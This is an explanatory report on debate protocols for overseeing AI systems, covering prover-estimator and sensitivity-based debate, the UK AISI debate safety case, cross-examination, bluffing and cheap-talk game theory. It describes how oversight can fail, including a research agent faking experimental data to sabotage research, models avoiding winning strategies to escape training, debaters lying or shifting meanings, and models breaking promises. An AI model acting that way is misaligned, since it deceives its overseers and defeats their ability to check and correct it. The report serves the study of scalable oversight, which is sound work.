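*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each subclaim and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge compares Bob's last estimate with the oracle's answer. Alice earns a reward in proportion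 to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. She can also earn rewards during the debate if Bob's estimates for the subclaims do not fit his earlier estimate for the claim they support.

Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says each has a 1% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and she will almost certainly pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw she cannot find herself.

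The same caution can defeat a true argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can again give each a 1% chance of being false and add that exactly one of them fails. By his account the conclusion is certainly false, yet Alice can point only to errors of one percentage point. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if she can find a stable breakdown of her claim. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is 100. An argument that draws on many overlapping pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ. (An earlier preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

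If Alice has no stable breakdown, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the method less useful but not less safe. The guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to train one.

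### Spot checks and sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its running example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Say there are 600 papers, and Alice says that 400 of them qualify. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 300 qualify, so at least 100 of her 400 do not. Bob can draw one of the 400 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper that does not qualify, without knowing beforehand which ones those are.

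Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says exactly 50 qualify. A single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check them all. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, and if he does, Alice loses.

Fractional block sensitivity, again written ρ, measures how sensitive an argument is. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 600 papers, it takes 100 reversals to remove the majority, so each of the 400 papers gets a weight of 1/100 and ρ is 4. If Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

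When an argument has d levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 questions.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does, and its guarantee covers each individual question. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. Even a judge who could see the whole tree of subclaims and had an honest Bob to help would need on the order of ρ^d oracle questions. To beat this bound, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works internally. The paper describes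 doing this the way the classical theorems do as implausible, since it would require something like reading the code of a person's judgment.

Low sensitivity also gives some protection against private facts, for the same reason that twenty unreadable bits did not matter when the question was whether the string had more than 400 ones. Suppose 30 of Alice's 400 papers rest on fraud that only the debaters know about. The judge would wrongly pass all 30, but the other 370 are still a majority. If 120 are fraudulent, only 280 qualify and Alice's claim is false. Bob's random draw then picks a fraudulent paper 30% of the time, and the judge rules for Alice whenever it does.

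### Doing without the opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to a different assumption. Debate requires two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on this. They look for protocols in which a single untrusted system convinces the judge.

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one prover can convince a weak judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But its proof depends on the mathematical details of the computation, and it fails once the computation includes queries to a black-box oracle. No single-prover protocol can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle, because if the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the judge has to check each one. Debate avoids this difficulty, which is a large part of its theoretical appeal.

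Chen and colleagues get around this in two special cases. In one, the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. In the other, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function with so much algebraic structure that a single question is enough. In both cases the judge must still be able to question the oracle, so removing the opponent doesn't help a judge who has no access to the facts.

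Signatures do help. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* considers an oracle that attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer. A system can then give the judge a signed answer, and the judge can confirm that it is genuine without asking the oracle. If the passport office signed its backlog figures, Alice could prove that the wait is nine weeks, and the judge would have to trust only the office. Doctors could sign medical judgments and laboratories could sign test results in the same way.

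The same paper proves that, without signatures, there are some computations with an oracle for which no protocol can both convince a judge and keep the underlying data hidden. It extends this result to debate. In its example, a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. An outsider can't run the tests without learning the secret, because the laboratory needs the molecule's structure.

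### Which premise each private fact breaks

Apart from the protocol with signed answers, these theorems share three premises.

- **Known input.** The judge has the question and all the material it refers to, or can read any part of it on demand.
- **Correct oracle.** The oracle's answers are true, or else they define what counts as true.
- **Decomposition.** The dispute breaks down into questions small enough for the oracle to answer.

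The debate theorems also assume that both debaters have the same input and the same oracle. Unlike other parts of game theory, they include no private messages or hidden hands of cards, except that cross-examination keeps some information from the separate copies of a debater. The kinds of private information described earlier violate these assumptions in different ways.

| What a debater knows | Premise that fails | What happens |
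|---|---|---|
| A line in a file that the judge can open at any point | None | The honest debater leads the judge to the line |
| A line in a file that nobody can show the judge | Known input | Different files can produce identical debates |
| A fraud that the published record does not reveal | Correct oracle | The judge answers the last question wrongly |
| A pattern learned from millions of cases | Decomposition | No series of small questions leads to the conclusion |
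| Its own real reason for an answer | Correct oracle | The judge has no record to check |
| A fact that its opponent does not know | Equal access for the debaters | An honest opponent may miss the false step |

The theorems give no assurance that debate works when one of their premises is false. Debate could still succeed, because the judge might guess well or a few errors might make no difference to the answer.

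Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suggest that such cases may be the norm. Work on scalable oversight has mostly assumed that AI systems are better than people at computation. Lechner and colleagues think it more likely that the systems will have learned facts about the world that people have not.

They also studied what happens when the judge is sometimes wrong. In their model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from a long series of verdicts, without ever seeing the right answers. For every number d above 1, they construct a problem that the debaters can learn with only d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, the debaters make on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, k wrong labels lead to roughly k mistakes plus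 a term that matters less as k grows. The result concerns specially constructed problems and does not show how often errors would multiply this way in real debates. But a private fact can mislead the judge in every debate that depends on it, so k may keep growing as long as training continues.

### The "good human input" assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper after each run.

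The sketch needs a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and it relies on prover-estimator debate for this. It needs evidence that the models are not avoiding winning strategies during training to escape being trained on them. It also needs what UK AISI calls good human input, meaning that judges, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they receive.

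To show where this last assumption comes in, UK AISI describes an imaginary process, M, that would develop every possible argument and counterargument and put every final question to a simulated human judge. M would take far too much computation to run. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. The theorems address only the first claim. M relies on the same judges as the debate, so it would make the same mistakes about any fact they don't know.

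UK AISI expects random errors to cancel out during training, so its sketch requires a limit only on systematic errors. It requires that people's judgments not differ too much from reality in any systematic way, nor the models that imitate people from those judgments.

Its examples of systematic human error are mostly biases and faults of reasoning, but missing information can have the same effect. If a thousand raters read the article about the fabricated caffeine trial, nearly all of them will pass it for the same reason, so averaging their ratings will not correct the error. Better training would not help, because they would need the emails to detect the fabrication.

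The research agent could easily be in this position. UK AISI lists faked experimental data among the ways such an agent might sabotage research. The agent saw its experiments run, whereas a judge reading the paper afterwards may have only the agent's account. The datacentre is reset after every run so different runs cannot coordinate. Unless the developers keep tamper-proof logs, the reset would destroy the records an honest debater could have used to expose the faked data.

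UK AISI suggests supporting the claim about human judgment with trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. It acknowledges that the results might not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answer. Mathematics is an especially easy test of how debate handles private information, because a judge who has the problem statement usually has all the facts.

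UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. Its suggestions include giving judges better tools and letting debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be systematically wrong. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar rule in 2018, which rewards a debater who admits that a question cannot be settled and argues this successfully. In the game with the locked file, Alice and Bob could then agree that the judge cannot learn bit 700, and the debate would end without a verdict. But a debater with a losing case would also have a reason to steer towards whatever the judge cannot check. Irving and colleagues warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and that developers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but did not.

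## Private messages and bluffing in imperfect-information games

In the debates described so far, everyone sees every statement, as everyone sees every move in chess. Poker players, however, bet without seeing each other's cards. Game theorists call poker a game of imperfect information because its players must act without knowing everything that has already happened.

In chess, both players see the whole board, but in a debate, information can be private in two ways. The first helps the judge, who questions each debater in a separate room so that Alice never learns what the judge asked Bob. The second helps Bob, who has read a report that the judge has not.

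### Questioning the debaters in separate rooms

Complexity theorists study debates with private messages as refereed games. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) describes a game in which a judge with limited computing power exchanges messages with two debaters who have unlimited computing power. All three can read the question. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and neither sees the messages between the judge and the other debater. A refereed game settles a problem if the debater on the correct side can win with high probability, whatever the opponent does.

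What such games can settle depends on what the debaters see and remember.

| What each debater sees and remembers | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Every message and every coin the judge tosses | PSPACE |
| Only its own messages, with one question each, asked at the same time | PSPACE |
| Only its own messages, over many rounds | EXP |
| Only its own messages, with gaps in its memory of earlier rounds | At least EXP^NP |

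EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the length of the question and p is a polynomial. It includes all of PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that a judge who questions the debaters separately over many rounds can decide every problem in EXP. They also proved the result for a single question to each debater. The power of games with a small fixed number of extra rounds was still an open problem in 2010, according to Gutoski's *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*.

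The advantage of separate rooms is easiest to see when the judge asks two copies of one debater about the same thing. Suppose Bob claims he can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, but no such colouring exists. The judge has the map and asks Bob for the colours of one pair of neighbours at a time. Bob remembers his answers, so he can invent colours as he goes, and on a huge map he may never be caught. Now suppose one copy of Bob is in a red room and another is in a blue room.

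1. The judge picks a border at random.
2. The judge asks the copy in the red room for the colours of both regions on that border.
3. The judge picks one of the two regions at random and asks the copy in the blue room for its colour.
4. Bob fails if the red room gives the same colour twice, or if the two rooms disagree about the region they share.

The copy in the blue room hears only the name of one region, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole map. That colouring must have at least one border with the same colour on both sides. If the judge picks that border, the copy in the red room must either give both regions the same colour or contradict the other copy about at least one of them. On a map with 100 borders, the judge therefore catches Bob at least once in 200 attempts on average, and has at least a 95% chance of catching him within 600 attempts. Agreeing on answers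 beforehand does not help the copies, because the agreed answers also amount to a fixed colouring.

A judge could check a map this small directly. For maps with more borders than anyone could sample, the proofs use algebraic encodings that spread a single flaw over many places. With these, cooperating provers in separate rooms can convince a judge of any true claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, note that many provers are no better than one if they can see all the messages.

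A debater who forgets is in the same position as a team of copies in separate rooms, since its later answers cannot depend on its earlier ones. Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor showed that refereed games between two such debaters can decide every problem in EXP^NP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP problems. Chen, McCauley and Singh call forgetting a strong assumption because it makes the debaters behave essentially like oracles.

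### Why separate rooms stop at EXP

If the debaters remember everything they hear, questioning them separately cannot let the judge decide problems outside EXP, because an exponential-time algorithm can find the best play for both sides. A polynomial number of messages gives a tree with at most exponentially many possible conversations. The algorithm cannot list every complete plan in a table like the ones for Hider and Chooser, because a complete plan needs a reply to everything the judge might say. A player with 20 separate decisions, each between two options, has 1,048,576 plans, so the table for an exponentially large tree would be far too big.

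In 1992, Koller and Nimrod Megiddo avoided the table by giving a weight to each sequence of a player's own moves instead of each complete plan. The weight is the probability that the player would make all those moves if the opponent's moves and the coin tosses allowed them. The player with 20 decisions needs 40 weights. At each decision, the weights of the options must add up to the weight of the player's earlier moves that led there.

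With the opponent's strategy fixed, the player's average score is a weighted sum. Finding the strategy with the best guaranteed score is then a linear program, a problem that maximizes a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size. This one is roughly as large as the game tree, so solving it takes exponential time. The method requires players to remember their own moves, so this limit does not cover debaters who forget.

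The limit still holds when an oracle is added, but the proof that separate questioning reaches all of EXP does not. According to *Class Description*, a catalogue entry on refereed games, the equality is known only for computations without an oracle. Feige and Kilian's proof uses the same kind of algebra as the proof of IP = PSPACE, and neither proof works with an oracle. When the dispute ends with a question to a person, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that the judge gains anything by questioning the debaters separately.

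### Cross-examination in AI debate

Barnes and colleagues brought separate questioning into AI debate because the dishonest debaters in their physics experiments kept changing what their words meant. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The dishonest debater meant only the ice when the opponent denied that the displacement increased, but meant both when the opponent denied that the water would spill. With 250 characters per argument, the honest debater could not reliably explain the switch to the judge.

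Under the cross-examination rule, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved just after the opponent made the argument, which meaning it intended. The copy does not know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, just as the copy in the blue room does not know which border the judge picked. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead. If the opponent later switches to the other meaning, the judge can see that it has contradicted its copy.

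(The procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination involves no copies and no hidden messages.)

Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are those a judge could verify from a written proof of polynomial length using random checks. Cross-examination still makes it harder to be evasive, but we can infer little from the NEXP result about debates between real systems.

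Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If teammates settle on a move by reasoning alone, their opponents can reason the same way and beat it. If they each choose at random, they will often fail to match. The minimax theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium here, because it assumes that each side can randomise as a unit, and teammates who cannot talk in secret have to randomise independently. Without an equilibrium, training might never converge.

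Barnes and colleagues proposed a version with partners for human debaters, who cannot be copied. Bob's partner waits outside, then reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner sees both answers and tries to guess which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins, on the theory that Bob changed his story to suit the later debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team whose chances with the judge have fallen below 50% should demand the test, whether or not it suspects a lie. This would be true even if a wrong guess lost the debate.

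Questioning copies of a debater separately forces a liar to commit to one story, but the judge still needs something to compare that story with. Cross-examination therefore does little about the passport backlog report, which only the debaters have read. If Bob decides at the start to say that expedited passports take two weeks, every later copy of him can say the same. Questions about page numbers and staffing figures may trip him up, unless he has settled on those details beforehand or can invent them the same way each time. In the colouring game, the judge can see from the map that a fixed colouring breaks the rule. Without the map, any consistent colouring would pass.

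### A debater who may be bluffing

Suppose the judge can obtain the backlog report, but only at some expense. Bob has read the report, but Alice knows only that it has a 50% chance of containing a line that proves Bob's case. The winner of the debate gets a pot of 1 point.

Bob can admit that he has no evidence, which gives Alice the pot, or claim to have it. If he claims it, Alice can concede the pot or challenge him. After a challenge, the judge gets the report and awards the pot to whoever was right. The loser also forfeits a stake of 1 point to the winner. Bob's score is as follows, and Alice's is always 1 minus his.

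| | Alice concedes | Alice challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has the evidence and claims it | 1 | 2 |
| Bob has no evidence but claims it | 1 | −1 |
| Bob admits he has none | 0 | 0 |

(In the last row, there is no claim for Alice to answer.)

Bob should always claim evidence that he has. Whether he should also claim evidence he lacks depends on how often Alice challenges, because a lie earns him a point if she lets it pass and loses him one if she challenges it. Whether Alice should challenge depends on how often Bob lies. If he never lies, a challenge always loses, but if he lies whenever he lacks evidence, half of his claims are false and challenging is worthwhile. Both therefore have to randomise, as Hider and Chooser do.

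Let c be the probability that Alice challenges a claim. A lie earns Bob 1 point if she concedes and costs him 1 if she challenges, while admitting the truth earns him nothing. He is willing to mix the two only if they are equally good:

(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1) = 0, so c = 1/2

Now let q be the share of Bob's claims that are false. A challenge gains Alice 2 points against a false claim and costs her 1 against a true one, while conceding leaves her with 0. She is willing to mix only if

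2q − (1 − q) = 0, so q = 1/3

For one in three of Bob's claims to be false, he must make one false claim for every two true ones. He has the evidence half the time, so he must lie in half of the cases where he lacks it.

In 200 debates, Bob truthfully claims to have evidence 100 times, falsely claims it 50 times, and admits 50 times that he has no evidence. Alice concedes to 25 of the false claims, so the wrong side wins 25 debates. If nobody could check his claims, Bob would claim evidence every time and wrongly win 100 debates. The threat of a check therefore halves the lies and cuts the wrong results by three quarters. Some lying has to remain, because if Bob stopped, Alice would have no reason to challenge him and he could start lying again.

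### What a larger stake does

A larger stake makes Bob lie more often in this game. With a stake of s points instead of 1, the same calculation gives a challenge rate of 1/(1 + s), and Bob lies with probability s/(1 + s) when he has no evidence.

| Stake | Bob lies when he has no evidence | Alice challenges a claim | Share of claims that are false | Debates with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
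| 0.25 | 20% | 80% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 43% | 28% |

A bigger stake makes it riskier for Bob to lie, but it also makes it riskier for Alice to challenge a true claim. Alice doesn't know whether Bob's claim is true, so she challenges less often, and Bob takes advantage by bluffing. Similarly, a bluff in poker is more likely to work with a large bet than with a small one.

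The remedy is to set the two penalties separately. A liar who gets caught loses f points, and a challenger who turns out to be wrong loses k. Alice then challenges with probability 1/(1 + f), and Bob, when he has no evidence, lies with probability k/(1 + f), provided k is no more than 1 + f. Raising f from 1 to 3 while k stays at 1 cuts Bob's lying from a half to a quarter. But Alice's challenges also fall from a half to a quarter, so the share of debates with the wrong result drops only from 12.5% to about 9.4%. Lowering k works better. If k is 0.1 and f is 1, Bob lies 5% of the time when he has no evidence, Alice still challenges half his claims, and about 1% of debates go wrong.

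Lying stops completely only when k, the amount Alice loses by making a mistaken challenge, is zero. But then she might as well dispute every claim, and the judge would have to pay for the report every time. When k is above zero, the threat of checking limits false claims but doesn't end them.

These results depend on Alice's ignorance. If she had also read the report, she would challenge every false claim and no true one, and even a small penalty would stop Bob from lying. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) uses such an informed checker in a payment scheme for the colouring problem. The first prover either supplies a valid colouring or gets $1 for saying that none exists. If it supplies a colouring, a second prover examines it and gets $1 for approving it. If the second prover instead claims that the colours match across a particular border, the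 judge checks only those two regions and pays $2 to whichever prover is right and nothing to the other. The second prover knows before objecting whether the objection will succeed, so it objects only to bad colourings, and the first prover does best to tell the truth.

If Alice is uninformed and the penalty for a mistaken challenge is more than 1 + f, she loses on average by challenging, even when Bob claims the evidence in every debate. She therefore always concedes and Bob always claims, so no one can infer from his claim whether the line is in the report. The judge could still send for the report, but the outcome is the same as if the report had been destroyed.

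## Claims that nothing can verify: cheap talk

Suppose the passport office deletes its backlog report after Alice and Bob have both read it. Alice says that an expedited passport takes nine weeks, Bob says two, and nobody can check either figure. Economists call statements like these cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. In the bluffing game, the judge could send for the report, and that threat discouraged some of Bob's lies, but deleting the report removes the threat.

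### Why the verdict carries no information

Suppose Alice must argue that the wait is nine weeks and Bob that it is two. Each cares only about winning, and the judge follows a fixed rule to turn their statements into a verdict. This judge tends to believe people who give details and finds long waits slightly more plausible than short ones. The table gives invented numbers for Alice's chance of winning.

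| | Bob gives only a figure | Bob adds details |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives only a figure | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alice adds details | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each debater does better by adding details, whatever the other does, so the honest one adds details from memory and the liar makes them up. Alice therefore wins 60% of the time whether the wait is really nine weeks or two, because the table is the same in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the judge is right 60% of the time in one and 40% in the other, or 50% overall.

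The same holds for any rule the judge could follow. Call each complete way the hidden facts might be a state of the world.

1. The debaters can make the same statements in every state, and the verdict depends only on their statements. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in every state.
2. By the minimax theorem, this game has a value v. One strategy guarantees Alice that chance of winning, and another lets Bob hold her to it.
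3. Both strategies are available in every state. If both debaters play optimally, Alice wins with probability exactly v in every state.

If Alice's side is true with probability p, the judge is right with probability

p × v + (1 − p) × (1 − v).

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The judge would do at least as well by skipping the debate and picking the answer that seemed more likely beforehand. Adding rounds makes no difference, because a strategy can be a complete plan for a debate of any fixed length. A judge who learns from experience will end up with some rule, and the same argument applies once the debaters have adapted to that rule.

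Irving and colleagues based the case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But when nothing can verify a debater's claims, the liar and the honest debater have exactly the same options. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model in which the judge performs one experiment on the world after the debaters finish, and the rewards depend on both the dialogue and the result. In the version the paper analyses most closely, the judge can verify any single feature of the world. The paper leaves lies out of that analysis because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then test and penalise it. When no such experiment is possible, the rewards depend on the dialogue alone.

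### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises about the debaters and the judge, and each suggests a way out.

| Premise | What may happen without it |
|---|---|
| A debater can say anything, whatever the facts | The honest side may have evidence that a liar cannot fake |
| Both debaters know all the relevant facts | The verdict may depend on a combination of facts that neither debater knows alone |
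| The debaters care only about winning | A debater may be partly honest because it dislikes lying or cares about the judge's decision |
| One debater's gain is the other's loss | The judge can threaten an outcome that is bad for both |
| The judge has no evidence of its own | A lie risks contradiction |

A sixth premise is that someone assigns the sides. If the debaters choose their own answers, any strategy that is optimal in one state is still optimal in all of them, so the reward cannot favour the truth. But the argument no longer rules out honesty, because a judge who tosses a coin whenever the debaters disagree gives them no reason to lie, and both might tell the truth out of habit.

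With a judge like that, even a slight dislike of lying would make honesty the better choice. It would do much less if the sides were assigned. The debater with the false side must either lie and win half the time, or concede and lose for certain, so its dislike of lying would have to outweigh half the value of a win. Developers can't assume that models dislike lying. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a 2026 study of promises made by language models, found that leading models easily break public promises when it serves their interests.

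### A judge with a little evidence

Suppose the judge's cousin recently applied for a passport, and her experience points to the right figure 70% of the time. The judge can ask her after the debate. If Alice has to argue that the answer is nine weeks and Bob that it is two, and both figures are equally likely to be right, the debate cannot raise the judge's accuracy above the 70% that the cousin alone provides.

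To see why, imagine that both debaters play the honest part whatever the actual wait, so Alice argues as she would if it were nine weeks and Bob argues as he would if it were two. Their statements then have the same probabilities in both states, and only the cousin's answer can separate the states. If the wait is nine weeks, Alice's strategy guarantees her at least her normal chance of winning in that state. If the wait is two weeks, Bob's strategy holds her to at most her normal chance in that state. The gap between her two normal chances therefore cannot exceed the gap that the cousin's answer alone could produce, which is 70% minus 30%, or 40 percentage points. That gap corresponds to an accuracy of 70%.

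The hidden-string debate does so much better because its judge can choose among many checks, and the debaters lead the judge to one that settles the dispute. Debate can help the judge find the most revealing check available, but it cannot increase how much that check reveals.

The cousin is far more useful if the debaters choose their own answers. Each debater names a figure, and if they disagree, the one whose figure fits the cousin's experience wins. This is the game from the start of the report with 70% in place of 80%, so both tell the truth, and the answer is always right. In theory, a cousin who was right 51% of the time would also be enough, but lying would then lower a debater's chance of winning by only one percentage point, which a training process could easily miss.

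Economists have studied elections with much the same structure. *Pandering and electoral competition* (Gratton, 2014) examines when two perfectly informed candidates will always propose the best policy to voters who have arbitrarily little information about which policy is best. According to *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), Watson showed in 1996 that a single adviser may report truthfully if its observations are correlated with the decision-maker's own and the decision-maker's information is likely to lead to a decision the adviser likes.

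Independent evidence is the most promising solution to cheap talk in AI debate, but it encourages honesty only if it favours the truth given everything the debaters know. If the debaters have read the cousin's emails and know that her passport arrived in two weeks, both will say two weeks, even though most people wait nine. A judge who is right on 70% of questions will still reward lies on the questions where the debaters can predict a mistake. The raters who see only the published caffeine trial are in this position, since both debaters know that the raters will find it sound.

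### An adviser who partly shares the listener's interests

Cheap talk can carry some information when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much in a model with one adviser, who knows a number, and one listener, who hears the adviser's message and chooses an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but for any given number the adviser wants a somewhat higher action than the listener does.

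Suppose the wait for a passport is between 0 and 15 weeks, with every length equally likely. A traveller wants to apply exactly that long before a trip. The adviser is more cautious and would like the traveller to apply three quarters of a week earlier than that. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual application date and the date they prefer.

If the traveller believed exact figures, the adviser would say 6.75 weeks when the wait was 6. The traveller would learn to subtract something, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. Vaguer statements can still be informative. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser uses three messages.

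| Message | True wait | Traveller's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 to 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Medium | 2 to 7 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Long | 7 to 15 weeks | 11 weeks |

When the wait is 6 weeks, the adviser wants a plan of 6.75 weeks. Saying "medium" produces a plan 2.25 weeks shorter than that, while saying "long" produces one 4.25 weeks longer. The adviser therefore truthfully says "medium", because the only available exaggeration would lead to a plan further from the one the adviser wants.

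At each boundary the adviser must find the two neighbouring messages equally good. To find the general rule, rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, and let b be the adviser's bias on that scale. If the intervals on either side of a boundary a have lengths ℓ and ℓ′, the traveller's two plans are a − ℓ/2 and a + ℓ′/2. The adviser's ideal plan, a + b, must lie halfway between them:

a + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 = a + b, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

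Each interval is longer than the last by 4b, which is three weeks in the example. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ, the lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Here b is 0.75/15, or 1/20, so the expression equals 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, and three is the maximum. If b is 1/4 or more, even two messages are impossible and the adviser can convey nothing.

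*Truthful AI Advisors*, a 2026 benchmark that puts eight language models in the adviser's role, gives the listener's mean squared error within an interval of length ℓ as ℓ²/12. By this formula, the three messages cut the traveller's mean squared error by about 81% compared with no advice. But the traveller can't count on getting that much. Valsecchi points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener treats every message as meaningless, and the adviser then has no reason to make it meaningful. (Crawford and Sobel's existence theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in its proof and published a corrected version.)

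The adviser is partly honest only because it dislikes overshooting, an interest it shares with the judge. Rewarding a debater for winning removes that shared interest. If Alice wins whenever the judge believes the wait is long, she wants the judge to believe that whether the true wait is one week or fourteen. She would never switch from "long" to "medium", so her message gives the judge no information about the wait.

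### Advisers whose motives are no secret

Some advisers want the same thing whatever the facts are, and everyone knows it. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives salespeople, politicians and lawyers as examples. In equilibrium, every message such an adviser uses must benefit the adviser equally, because otherwise the adviser would send only the most beneficial one. The advice can still be informative if the listener has more than two options.

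In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass one of two reforms or neither. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker needs to be at least 75% sure that a reform is good before passing it. The think tank gets 2 points if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 point if the lawmaker passes the first, and 0 if the lawmaker passes neither. If the lawmaker trusted the think tank completely, it would always recommend the second reform.

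Suppose instead that the think tank sometimes recommends the second reform when the first is the good one. Out of 600 cases, the second reform is good in 300, and the think tank recommends it in all of them. In the other 300, it recommends the first reform 200 times and the second 100 times. A recommendation of the second reform, which the think tank prefers, is then correct in 300 cases out of 400. That leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and willing to pass the second reform half the time, so the think tank expects 1 point from either recommendation and has no reason to deviate. The lawmaker therefore learns something from the advice and can trust a recommendation of the first reform, which is always correct.

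This doesn't help in a debate with only two verdicts. Alice either wins or loses, so messages that are equally valuable to her must give her the same chance of winning, and the verdict again carries no information.

Cheap talk may help with a single AI adviser that earns the same reward for any answer the judge accepts. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a seller who wants to sell one of several products and doesn't care which. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which product is best, because a false comparison brings no extra sales. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, likewise found that an expert with transparent motives can credibly communicate information across different dimensions of a question.

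This honesty requires the seller to be exactly indifferent between the products. If the seller earned slightly more on one product and the buyer didn't know which, the buyer could no longer take a recommendation at face value. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, found that persuasion is generically impossible when the sender's preferences don't depend on the facts but are not fully public either. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives*, a 2023 study of the case with two possible states, found that only some equilibria survive when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts. A trained model probably has small preferences among answers that its developers don't know about, so honesty that requires perfectly known motives is a weak basis for oversight.

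### Two advisers and one number

A second adviser gives the listener another claim to compare with the first. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two perfectly informed advisers who speak publicly, one after the other. According to Valsecchi, they showed in 2001 that the listener never learns everything this way, but always gains from consulting both advisers if their biases are opposed, as when one wants the traveller to apply too early and the other too late.

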